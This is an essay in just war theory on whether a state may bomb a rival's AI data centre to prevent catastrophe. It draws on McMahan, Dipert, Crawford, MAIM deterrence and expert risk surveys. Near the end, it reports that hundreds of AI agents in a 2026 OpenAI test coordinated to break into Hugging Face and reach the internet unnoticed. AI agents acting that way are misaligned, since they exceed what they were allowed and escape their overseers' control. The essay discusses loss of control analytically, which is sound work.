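Everyone except pacifists accepts defence against armed aggression as a just cause for war. Many theorists also accept the rescue of people whose own government is massacring them, but few other causes are widely accepted. Aggression ordinarily means that one state deliberately uses force against another's territory or independence. State B is preparing to run a computation on its own undisputed territory, which is not aggression in this sense. If State A bombs the building, A is the aggressor on the ordinary view.

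To avoid this result, A must show that someone in B is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be attacked. Force against a liable person does not wrong him, as long as it is necessary to avert the danger and not excessive. Being liable is different from deserving punishment. A burglar who has run off may deserve prison, but the householder is no longer permitted to shoot him, because that would protect nobody.

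### McMahan on people who have not attacked yet

McMahan's central problem in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* is whether anyone can be liable before an attack. He starts with the case in favour, arguing that all defence is preventive because nobody can defend himself against harm he has already suffered. Even an attacker in the middle of an assault may repent or be disabled by a kidney stone, so an attack in progress is only very good evidence that harm is coming. A government might in principle have equally good evidence of an attack next year.

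McMahan then complicates this with a hypothetical five-year-old boy. Doctors find that he has a rare combination of genes that gives its bearer a more than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he gets. He torments animals and bullies his playmates, but he has committed no crime. McMahan thinks many people would reluctantly agree to lock the boy up for life as a kind of quarantine. This would still be an injustice to him, because he is dangerous but has done nothing to forfeit his rights, and society might owe him as normal and happy a life as it could arrange. The case is a difficulty for Vergara's test, since the boy is almost certain to violate people's rights and is still not liable.

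Traditional just war theory holds that people are liable to attack only while they actively pose a threat. By this standard, no target of a preventive war is liable, because an attack on someone who already poses a threat would not be preventive. McMahan rejects this standard. He holds that people are liable when they are morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, and that they can become responsible well before they attack anyone. A war against people who are not liable is unjust even if it succeeds. McMahan notes elsewhere that harming innocent people is sometimes an effective way to achieve a good aim, so a war might reduce the threat of terrorism and still be unjust.

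### The conspirator

McMahan's main example is a man with an illness that will temporarily paralyse him in about a week. An old enemy tells him, with obvious pleasure, that he will kill him while he is helpless. The man finds the enemy's diary detailing the plan, but the police think he is paranoid, and only one hospital has the machines to keep him alive. McMahan thinks the man is permitted to kill the enemy now. Unlike the boy, the enemy has begun to carry out a plan of murder.

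In another version, the enemy has made no plan but has formed a firm intention to kill, and he announces it. McMahan thinks that even this is enough, because forming the intention greatly raises the victim's risk of death and the enemy is responsible for that. Lee disagrees in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, because the laws on conspiracy and attempt punish people for crimes they have not yet carried out only after they have taken some step to act on their intention. He also adopts the lawyer Yoram Dinstein's idea that a state may strike first when the other side has committed itself to attack in a way that it can hardly reverse.

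Suppose B's leaders had written down a plan to use the new system to disarm A. McMahan could then regard the data centre as the first stage of an attack. Lee would probably ask whether B could still turn back, and six months before the run it could. McMahan's view seems better if A would be helpless afterwards, since the paralysed man doesn't have to wait until his enemy is standing over the bed. But neither view supports A's case as things are, because B has no hostile plan, even though it has taken many steps.

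McMahan treats Israel's raid on Osirak as a rough real-life case of the conspirator. Iraq had refused to sign the armistice agreements of 1949 and so remained officially at war with Israel. After Iran attacked the reactor in 1980, an official Baghdad newspaper wrote that the reactor was meant for use against "the Zionist enemy". A newspaper statement may not prove much, but State A lacks even that much evidence of hostile intent.

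People can also become liable through a smaller wrong they are already committing. In McMahan's example, a violent, jealous husband holds his wife captive for the last two days before the army sends him abroad for a year. Two days of captivity would not justify killing him, but she also has good reason to fear for her life, and McMahan thinks the captivity and the threat to her life together may justify it. The smaller wrong has to be connected with the larger one, so she would gain no right to attack him if his only current wrong were cheating on his taxes. Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran could play the same part in the case for Israel's strike in 1967, because it arguably violated Israel's rights and was also a sign of worse to come.

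This gives an agreement to limit AI a moral function that its supporters could emphasize more. State B has not signed such an agreement, but if it had and was secretly breaking it, the breach would be the kind of wrong required, small by itself but connected with a possible catastrophe.

### Reckless and careful drivers

In *Self-Defense*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson starts with a driver who wants to kill someone and turns his truck whichever way the victim turns. Hardly anybody doubts that the victim may kill the driver first. B's engineers differ from the driver because they don't want anyone to die.

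The people in B may be like the drunk lorry driver, who wishes nobody any harm. He too is liable on nearly every account, because he knows he could easily kill somebody, or refuses to think about it, and has no good enough reason to take the risk. So even if A cannot show an intent to injure, which is Walzer's first condition, it can still argue that people in B have made themselves liable.

The analogy also limits what A may do. Only the driver is liable, not his passenger or the mechanic who repaired his brakes. A bystander who can stop him by taking the keys may not shoot him. The driver is also liable only if he is reckless, meaning that a sensible person in his place would see the danger.

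Someone can also endanger others without being at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the standard example of a conscientious driver who maintains her car and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian, who can survive only by destroying the car with the driver in it. On the culpability account, which the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defends, a person is liable only if she is to blame, so this driver is not. As McMahan explains Ferzan's view, killing someone blameless may be excusable but is not justified, even when the threat is real. Under McMahan's own standard of responsibility, the driver is liable. She, unlike the pedestrian, chose to do something that she knew carried a small risk of killing people, so it seems fairer that she should die if one of them must. Thomson allows the victim to kill even a driver whom someone else has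 drugged into a frenzy, because the driver will otherwise violate the victim's right to life.

Philosophers have not settled this. McMahan (2018) gives up his earlier claim that killing an innocent threatener is normally wrong whether or not the person is responsible for the threat.

A could argue that B's engineers are liable to attack even if they have behaved well, as the conscientious driver is. But the pedestrian may act against the driver only after her car has left the road. An hour earlier she was one of millions of careful drivers, and nobody was entitled to destroy her car because it might one day swerve. B's run has not started, so its engineers are in the driver's earlier position. A will answer that the run is far more dangerous than an ordinary drive. If so, people who know that and start it anyway are hardly being careful, and their case resembles the drunk driver's. The case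 of the blameless builder therefore matters mainly when he has good reason to think the project is safe but is wrong.

### Soldiers who have not heard of the plan

McMahan concludes that a preventive war can be just in principle but very rarely is in practice, partly because people are bad at predicting what governments will do and partly because of who gets killed.

While an act of aggression is only a plan, the soldiers who would carry it out may know nothing about it and may have done nothing to raise anyone's risk. But a preventive war has to attack them, because political leaders and senior officers are usually out of reach or unwise to target. Most of the dead would therefore resemble the boy with the dangerous genes much more than the enemy with the diary. Some would have left the army before the planned attack took place.

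One reply is that soldiers make themselves liable to attack by being ready to obey unjust orders. McMahan rejects this because Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s suggested that most people will hurt someone if an apparent authority orders them to, and it would be absurd to treat most people as liable to attack. He has more sympathy with a narrower version, in which a soldier who enlists commits himself to fight when told to, and so may come to share responsibility once his government plans an unjust war, even if he hasn't heard of the plan. Conscripts would bear very little of this responsibility, so it would justify little harm to them. A preventive war would still involve intentionally killing many people who are barely liable or not liable at all, and could be right only as a way to avoid disaster.

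A raid on a data centre is better than such a war in one way. To win a war against an army, a state has to attack soldiers, whereas State A wants to destroy chips and would achieve its aim even if the building were empty. The deaths are a foreseen side effect, and many people think causing deaths that way is less wrong than intending them. But this doesn't make anybody in the building liable to be killed.

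### Whether exposing people to a risk of death wrongs them

A can also argue that imposing a grave risk is a wrong in its own right, whether or not any harm follows.

Suppose somebody plays Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbour. The gun doesn't fire, and the neighbour never finds out. Almost everyone agrees that the neighbour was still wronged, and that any witness could have used force to protect him. People have a claim not to have their lives put at risk without their consent or a very good reason. If B's run is what A fears, it imposes a one-in-ten chance of death on about eight billion people who have not agreed to it. Even Vergara, who requires a highly certain violation of rights, might have to accept that this is one, because B would certainly be imposing the risk, even though the catastrophe itself would be unlikely.

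On this view, A would be defending everybody, including B's own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane approach preventive war in a similar way in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004). They start from everyone's basic human rights and assume that force may sometimes be used to stop massive violations already under way, then ask when states may also use force to prevent them. They would allow preventive force only through institutions that hold the attacker to account.

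Timing is still a difficulty, because B won't impose the risk until the run starts and is only preparing for now. A can probably make its best case by combining the examples of the conspirator and the drunk driver. B doesn't plan to kill anybody, but it does plan to do something risky on a set date. It is like a man who has announced that he will drive his lorry home after tonight's party and has already started drinking. He intends to drive, though not to crash, and if driving would be reckless, his intention and preparations can make him liable to some force before he starts the engine.

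B will reply that every state imposes risks on foreigners. Its power stations pollute, its laboratories keep dangerous viruses, and its airliners occasionally crash in other countries. Blum and Luban (2014) give this reply some support in *Unsatisfying Wars*. They argue that every state has to live with a reasonable amount of danger, and that none may keep fighting until its own risk is close to zero, because war moves the risk onto other people, many of them innocent. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that people who demand far stricter protection from foreign enemies than from crime, disease or environmental hazards are probably exaggerating the foreign danger.

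A passes this test easily if its fears are accurate, because no country lets its own factories impose anything close to a 10% chance of death on people. For comparison, a person's yearly chance of dying on the roads in the United States is on the order of one in ten thousand, about a thousandth of that.

Nuclear weapons are a harder comparison. The nuclear powers have exposed billions of people to a risk of death for decades without asking them, and it would be strange to conclude that every country without nuclear weapons has a just cause for war against them. Defenders of nuclear weapons say that they prevent wars and so make people safer overall. B can similarly argue that its system might cure diseases that kill millions. A needs a standard for when a risk is bad enough to be a just cause for war, and no generally accepted one exists. Still, hardly anyone would accept a one-in-ten chance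 of extinction in exchange for new medicines, and B has no right to accept it on everyone's behalf.

The principle also applies to A. Its strike would impose a 2% chance of nuclear war on people in B and elsewhere who have not consented to it either. A can answer that the strike would also give these people some protection from extinction, but it cannot treat the lack of consent as decisive against B and ignore it in its own case.

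B's leaders may also sincerely believe that the run is safe, but this excuses them only if the belief is reasonable, since drunk drivers often sincerely believe that they drive well. If B's scientists tested smaller systems, took A's arguments seriously and put the chance of disaster at one in a million, nobody in B is liable on the culpability account, even if A turns out to be right. On McMahan's account, they may be liable if A is right, because they knowingly went ahead despite warnings. But he also holds that people cannot be responsible for a threat that does not exist. If A attacks and is wrong about the run, it will therefore have killed innocent people, even if it sincerely believed the run was dangerous.

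### Comparing wars to protect the environment

A few philosophers have asked whether a state may go to war to stop another from causing an environmental disaster. The comparison is useful because neither the polluting state nor State B is invading anyone or trying to hurt anyone.

Betz (2019), in *Preventive Environmental Wars*, argues that there is a just cause for preventing the worst effects of climate change. He points out that if an armed attack did damage of the same type and scale, nobody would doubt that its victims had a just cause. He avoids basing this argument on the rights of future generations because of the Non-Identity Problem. A different climate policy would change who meets whom and which children are born, so many victims of warming would never have existed under that policy, and it is hard to say that warming made them worse off. AI avoids this difficulty because B's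 run could kill people who are alive now.

Meisels (2025), in *Environmental Ethics of War*, surveys several other arguments. Robyn Eckersley likens the spread of radioactive or toxic material across a border to an armed attack, because the material enters another country without consent and can do equally serious damage. Marcus Hedahl and Kyle Fruh argue that greenhouse gas emissions are a form of aggression against low-lying countries such as Tuvalu, which rising seas may destroy, and that these countries could in principle have the right to attack the facilities that produce the gases. Meisels finds it very difficult to justify force in response to large emissions, because they are still normal behaviour among states. B could make the same argument about large training runs.

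A loss of control is closer to Eckersley's case. If Sweden had learned in early 1986 that the engineers at Chernobyl were about to run a test with a one-in-ten chance of killing everybody in Sweden, and Moscow had refused to call it off, it would have been very strange to tell the Swedes that this was an internal Soviet matter. Liability is also easier to assign than it is for climate change, because a few people decide whether to start a training run, while millions of people each contribute a little to climate change.

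The same writers are much less supportive of war itself. Betz thinks environmental wars are probably wrong overall at present, because they would be counterproductive and harm many people who are not liable. Meisels prefers boycotts and sanctions, and limited force if those fail. This debate therefore gives A some support for its cause, but very little for bombing.

### The claim that building superintelligence is an act of war

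Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) make the bolder claim that building superintelligence is itself an act of war. If they are right, A would have a just cause of the familiar kind and would not need these analogies.

The claim comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could quickly invent weapons that nobody else could match, and might even undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise never to do so, just as Russia would not believe American assurances, and would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, and his colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defence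 with aggression, because the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for total dominance.

A country entirely at another's mercy has lost much of its independence, even if it is never attacked, and states have long claimed a right to fight for their independence. If a government openly sought that kind of power over all other countries, its rivals would have a serious complaint even before it used force.

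But Hendrycks and Khoja treat building superintelligence and seeking dominance through it as the same thing. A government might build the system for medical research, or because it fears that someone else will build it first. They connect the two by pointing out that rivals cannot trust the builder. That is a fact about the rivals' fears, but liability depends on what the builder has done.

They also write that if a state protects its project against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency and negotiations, others will have ample confirmation of its belligerent intentions. The refusal to negotiate is some evidence of such intentions. The protection, like the fortress in Grotius's example, is very weak evidence, because any government that has heard threats against its data centres would protect them, whatever it meant to do with them.

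Another difficulty is that the claim applies to a government's own companies as well as its rivals'. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most of the leading AI companies are planning an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement, and that such a project would clearly warrant disruption. They quote the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both American. An American official who adopts the argument would have to admit that American companies are preparing an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja can accept this, since MAIM is supposed to restrain every great power, but a government cannot consistently use their argument only against its rivals.

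They concede that building superintelligence is not yet widely regarded as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may well be right about what governments will come to accept, but governments can accept a practice that is wrong, and many moralists still condemn the threat to destroy cities. An agreement against building superintelligence would strengthen the case for a strike, but only if it existed beforehand. An attacker cannot appeal to a rule that it only expects other states to adopt later.

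Without a hostile plan or a broken agreement, the case for war rests mostly on the old argument about the balance of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI could "rupture the balance of power", and Hendrycks and Khoja describe sabotage as an effort to maintain some balance. Total domination would be far worse than the shifts of power that worried eighteenth-century governments, but the size of the danger doesn't make whoever is building the AI an aggressor.

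### The 200 people in the data centre

If A is right about the danger, some of the people in B who are responsible for it are liable, but they may not be in the building.

The executives who approved the run are the clearest case, as long as they knew about the danger or ought to have known. They could stop the project and have chosen not to. But they probably work in another city, so A's bombs would miss them, much as a preventive war usually misses the generals who planned the aggression.

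Engineers vary more in how responsible they are. Someone who designed the run and dismissed the warnings resembles the drunk driver. A colleague who raised the alarm, lost the argument and stayed to work on safety is much harder to condemn, and a technician who replaces faulty chips may know no more about the danger than a newspaper reader. Walzer allows attacks on munitions workers in their factories during a war because they make what soldiers need to fight, while farmers who feed the same soldiers keep their immunity. That reasoning might cover some engineers if B were already using its AI in a war against A, but it doesn't cover them in peacetime.

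The guards help the project, because they would stop a saboteur at the gate. But they would do the same job at a bank, and it would be surprising if someone lost his right to life by checking passes. Even if they are soldiers, they are doing nothing hostile to A. The cleaners and canteen staff are not liable on any plausible account. Their work keeps the building usable, but so does the water company's, and if that were enough for liability, almost everybody in B would be liable.

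So A should assume that most of the 200 have done nothing to lose their protection. It cannot use the executives' actions to justify killing them, and must count them as innocent people it expects to kill.

Whether the project is private matters only a little. The invented case treats the run as B's own, but suppose a company owns the data centre and B's government merely allows it to operate. A company cannot commit aggression in the traditional sense, but on an account based on individual responsibility, its executives are just as responsible as ministers would be. Betz notes that Michael Gross and David Luban suggest corporations could become liable to preventive attack by failing to cut their emissions, and the same reasoning would extend to an AI company.

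If a private company carries out the run, B's government is responsible mainly for failing to prevent it. The government might not know how dangerous the project is, and it could stop the company with a court order and a few police officers. Until A has shown B its evidence and asked it to act, B's government has not done much wrong. If it sees strong evidence and protects the company anyway, it bears a large share of the responsibility. A also has less reason to fear domination when the project is private, because a company's wish to sell a product is weak evidence of its government's plans for its neighbours.

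### Just cause for each of the three dangers

A has no just cause for war if it fears only a loss of relative power. B's people may work hard, invent things and grow rich without violating anyone's rights, so their success doesn't make them liable to attack.

The threat of domination can be a just cause, because states may defend their independence, but only if people in B intend to subjugate A and have started to act on that intention, as the enemy with the diary has. A powerful AI system isn't enough, since B could have one without any such intention. A has found no such plan, so it has no just cause on this ground either, though a single authentic document revealing one could change that.

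Loss of control is a harder case. Under traditional theory there is no just cause, because B is not attacking anybody. That seems too restrictive if a few people are about to risk everyone's life without permission. The better view is that recklessly imposing such a risk can be a just cause if the danger is real and those responsible either understand it or have no good excuse for not understanding it. State A believes the danger is real. Nothing in the case suggests that A has told B why, and until it does, it will have trouble showing that B's leaders are reckless and not simply mistaken.

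## Weighing the evidence that a project is dangerous

State A has a just cause only if the danger is real, and its government has to judge that from the reports of spies and scientists, who may be mistaken. The traditional criteria list what must be true before a state may fight, but not how sure a government must be that it is true.

### Dipert on what an attacker can know

The philosopher Randall Dipert argues in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War* (2006) that people object to preventive war mostly because governments usually know very little about what an enemy will do years from now. He thinks a government that did know could be justified in attacking.

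Dipert imagines a state that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that its neighbour will attack in two years. Far fewer people will die if it strikes now, and nothing else will stop the attack. Dipert thinks the state is permitted to strike and probably has a duty to. Real governments never have such knowledge, but he believes they occasionally come close enough. In another example, a man who has attacked the family next door, and has sworn to do so again, receives a mortar. The police won't help, the family has no defence against the weapon, and nobody can find out which day he will use it. Dipert would let the family attack the man first.

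Dipert argues that a preventive attack is permissible if the threat to the state's existence is substantial, the enemy's attack will eventually come and will be unjust, and waiting seriously increases the risk. The government must also have strong grounds for believing each of these things, not just feel sure of them. It must have looked for contrary evidence and found little, and it must have reason to think that its sources, such as satellite pictures, have usually been right before. The evidence has to make the threat "all but certain". Dipert relaxes this standard somewhat when the threat is graver and tightens it when the danger is further off, but he never permits war over an attack that is only "somewhat likely".

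Like Vergara, he treats imminence as a rough guide to certainty. He explains that a government that waits receives new information and has time to find mistakes in its reasoning, so the earlier it attacks, the more likely it is to be wrong.

Dipert expects technology to make preventive war justifiable more often. Governments once learned of an attack on a distant province from a letter that anyone could have forged, and few people would say they had to wait for better proof before defending it. A modern government with satellites and intercepted calls may have better evidence than that of an attack that hasn't happened yet. But the letter reported something that had already happened, while an intercepted call reveals at most what somebody plans to do, and they may change their mind. The difference is larger with AI, because satellites can't show how a model will behave before it has been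 trained.

Knowing that someone will cause harm is also not enough to justify attacking them. McMahan's five-year-old with the dangerous genes will almost certainly kill people, but he hasn't lost any rights. Dipert sets such worries aside because he sees war purely as protection and thinks that no enemy deserves to be attacked. But liability doesn't depend on desert, so A needs both good evidence and a target who is liable to attack.

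Dipert ran computer simulations of a repeated game to find out how accurate a government must be. In each round, two players chose whether to attack. Some players only retaliated. Others also struck first when the opponent was about to attack, and sometimes did so by mistake. The second group often did better, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction. But total destruction rose once mistaken strikes went much above 10%. Dipert therefore suggests that a state needs to be right about 90% of the time, although he warns that this figure is very sensitive to the payoffs he chose. It is a rough guide at best, partly because his players survive thousands of rounds, which makes the game a poor model of nuclear war or extinction.

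### Crawford's case for a high bar

The political scientist Neta Crawford published *The Slippery Slope to Preventive War* (2003) shortly before the invasion of Iraq. She would allow a first strike only under four conditions. The state must be protecting its people's lives, not wider interests such as access to markets. Strong evidence must point to an inevitable war within days or weeks. The strike must be likely to reduce the threat, and there must be no other option that would work in time.

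The evidence must cover the other side's intentions as well as its capability. Crawford judges intentions by whether the other side has recently done harm or announced that it wants to do so soon, and whether it is moving its forces into position.

She refuses to count fear as evidence. People who have suffered one surprise attack stay afraid for years, and a government that attacks whenever it is afraid will always find another reason to attack. She calls this "paranoid aggression". States also mobilise out of fear, and from outside this can look just like preparing to attack. Secrecy is weak evidence too, since a state may be hiding weapons it wants only as a deterrent.

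She argues that if a powerful state announces a doctrine of attacking potential threats, others arm themselves out of fear or resentment. This is especially relevant to AI. Once officials in A talk openly about bombing data centres, B has a strong reason to bury its own and surround them with missiles, and A's analysts may then report these defences as a warning sign.

Crawford does not want the bar set so high that nobody can stop a real attacker. She and Dipert both demand evidence of hostility, but they disagree mainly about how early an attack may come. Dipert would permit one years in advance if the evidence were good enough, while Crawford thinks preventive wars assume a perfect knowledge of the enemy's intentions that nobody has. Chatterjee, in *The Ethics of Preventive War*, likewise says the bar is higher for preventive force partly because a mistake is more likely.

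Her two tests of intention suit the fear that B will dominate others, but not the fear that B will lose control of its AI, because B could pass both tests and still start a training run that kills everyone. What she writes about fear applies in both cases, since people can be as wrong about a machine as about an enemy.

### Whether the project is what A's spies believe

When A's ministers call B's project dangerous, they are claiming first that B will carry out the kind of run A's spies describe, a very large one aimed at superintelligence, and second that such a run could end in catastrophe. A spy has special knowledge only about the first claim, and a professor of computer science only about the second. The 10% in the table for the invented case applies only to the second claim.

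MIRI's draft agreement describes how governments might check the first. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would combine records of chip sales, power consumption, challenge inspections, interviews with researchers and tips from whistleblowers. Suppose an alliance has forbidden the most dangerous runs and uses signs like these to search for violations. Of facilities like B's, 2% hide a forbidden project. The signs catch 90% of the real ones, and wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. For 1,000 facilities, that gives these numbers:

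| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden project | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The alliance flags 67 facilities, and 18 of them hide a forbidden project, so the chance that a flagged facility hides one is about 27%. Most people guess close to 90%, because they forget that harmless facilities are so common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If the alliance bombed all 67, with 200 people in each, it would kill 9,800 people at the 49 harmless sites.

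The example also shows that Dipert's 90% could mean either the accuracy of the signs or the share of flagged sites that are real. The signs correctly classify 95% of harmless facilities and 90% of real ones, so an intelligence chief could truthfully call them more than 90% accurate. Yet 73% of attacks on flagged sites would be mistakes. A minister should therefore ask what share of the flagged sites are real.

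The result depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of facilities hide a forbidden project. If one in five did, 82% of flagged facilities would have one. If only one in 500 did, about 3.5% would. Nobody knows the true rate. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist today but may in future. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, dangerous projects will fit into ever smaller data centres, which are far more numerous than large ones.

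More evidence helps a great deal if it is independent. A second sign with the same error rates, based on a different source, would raise the 27% to about 87%. A second report that only restates the first would leave it at 27%.

State A knows the site and the starting date but not what the run is for. It will struggle to find out from outside, because a company that only operates existing models needs similar chips and a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to verify how their owners use them. Suppose A has one warning sign and is 27% sure that the project is dangerous. If a dangerous project has a 10% chance of causing extinction, the chance of extinction from this run is 27% of 10%, or 2.7%.

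### What went wrong over Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented much of the evidence to the UN Security Council the following February, and the invasion began in March. American-led teams then searched for more than a year. They found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons and abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991.

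The analysts had reason to begin with a high base rate. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear bomb than the CIA had thought, and Iraqi officials then lied to them for years. By 2002 most analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding weapons. When UN inspectors returned that November and found no stockpiles, officials in Washington took this as a sign of how well Iraq hid them. They would also have taken finding weapons as confirmation, so the inspections weren't testing their belief.

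Some of the evidence was also much weaker than it seemed. The claim about mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence questioned him, and he later admitted inventing the story. The CIA believed that Iraq had ordered aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but specialists at the Department of Energy correctly thought they were for ordinary rockets. Papers about uranium from Niger were forgeries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency announced before the invasion.

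A specialised chip is at least as ambiguous as an aluminium tube. A's analysts could easily repeat the other mistakes, by trusting one engineer who has fled B, or by treating the failure to find a secret laboratory as proof that B has hidden it well.

Dipert thinks it was highly rational to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, since even some of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders believed it, but he doubts that such weapons were a grave enough threat to justify war. He thinks the evidence for biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short of the standard. That seems about right, though it means that a government can reason well, meet the standard and still be wrong.

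One safeguard is to show the evidence to others. Dipert argues that if a government can't persuade like-minded countries with their own intelligence services, that is strong evidence that it hasn't met the standard. According to Chatterjee's summary, the philosopher Michael Blake wants states to put their case to an impartial international community for a similar reason. Dipert also concludes that the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough in 2003, but allies share intelligence, and their agreement isn't independent confirmation if they relied on the same report.

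### Whether such a project would cause a catastrophe

The largest surveys on the second claim come from AI Impacts, a research group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel of experts. Its most recent figures on the claim are in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

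| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (1,321 on this question) | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| The institute's experts | May–June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

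Individuals' estimates go much further in both directions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his personal view and that he considers the risk from today's models low. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two more estimates: about 50%, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and reportedly 70% within three years, if nobody regulates or slows the technology, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

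Survey estimates of the risk depend on who answers. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey replied, and Portfolio notes that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50% before the talk. People who attend a lecture about extinction are presumably more worried than most, and the same may be true of people who choose a career in AI safety.

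Researchers' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In the 2024 survey, they gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The questions are so similar that the 56-year gap suggests many respondents don't have firm opinions. It would be unwise to treat their answers about extinction as accurate to within a few percentage points.

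The reported outcomes also differ. "Disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive without control. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a study in which 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 kinds of risk, but the study counted a loss of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe. A government looking for support could quote that 10% beside Hubinger's as if both referred to the same outcome.

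None of these people were estimating the danger of a single training run. The researchers' figure covers all future AI, built by anyone at any time, while A's 10% covers only what B will start in six months. If the total risk is 10% and many projects share it, most of them must be less dangerous than that. A could plausibly reply that a run aimed directly at superintelligence is far more dangerous than average, but A would need a separate argument for the 10%.

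Some experts decline to give a number. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that when Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, questioned 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk by 2050 at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, calls 10% within a decade a not unreasonable estimate but adds, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A's 10% is also a reasonable guess with no measurement behind it.

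### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. The researchers running the test didn't know about the break-in at the time. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says 700 agents took part in the attack. It presents the attack as an example of a system pursuing its assigned goal by illegal or dangerous means, as people worried about AI have long expected.

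Since July, sceptics can no longer say that this happens only in artificial laboratory tests, because the agents found means that nobody had authorised, cooperated on a large scale and attacked a real company. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

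The break-in should raise someone's estimate of the risk of extinction only to the extent that she thinks such incidents are more likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. If she put the risk at 10% beforehand and thinks a break-in is twice as likely in the first case, her estimate should rise to about 18%. If she would expect careless testing to cause break-ins in either case, her estimate should hardly change.

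The incident is evidence that AI systems pursue goals in unwanted ways and that their developers may fail to notice, which are the early steps of the argument about loss of control. It is much less informative about the later steps, because OpenAI contained the agents once it discovered them, and breaking into computers falls far short of killing eight billion people.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking somebody into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a second doctorate in microbiology, answers that making one requires getting the sequence, temperature and order of every step right, and that drug design would be easy if biology were so simple. Xing's objection is strong against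 present systems but weaker against superintelligence, which would by definition be better at microbiology than Xing, though Larsen's argument then depends on abilities that nobody has observed.

### What standard of proof fits an event that has never happened

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects in the same article that predictions of extinction aren't falsifiable, so no observation could prove them wrong. She has a point, because someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction hasn't been refuted if the world is still here in ten years. After a strike, A would be even less able to check whether the threat had been real than the invaders of Iraq, who could search the country. A could capture every document in B and still not learn whether the model would have escaped.

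People can reason about the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, concluded that it could not, and trusted the answer because they understood the physics. Nobody understands AI well enough to do a comparable calculation, but researchers can separately test parts of the argument that a project is dangerous, for example by checking whether systems resist correction more as they become more capable.

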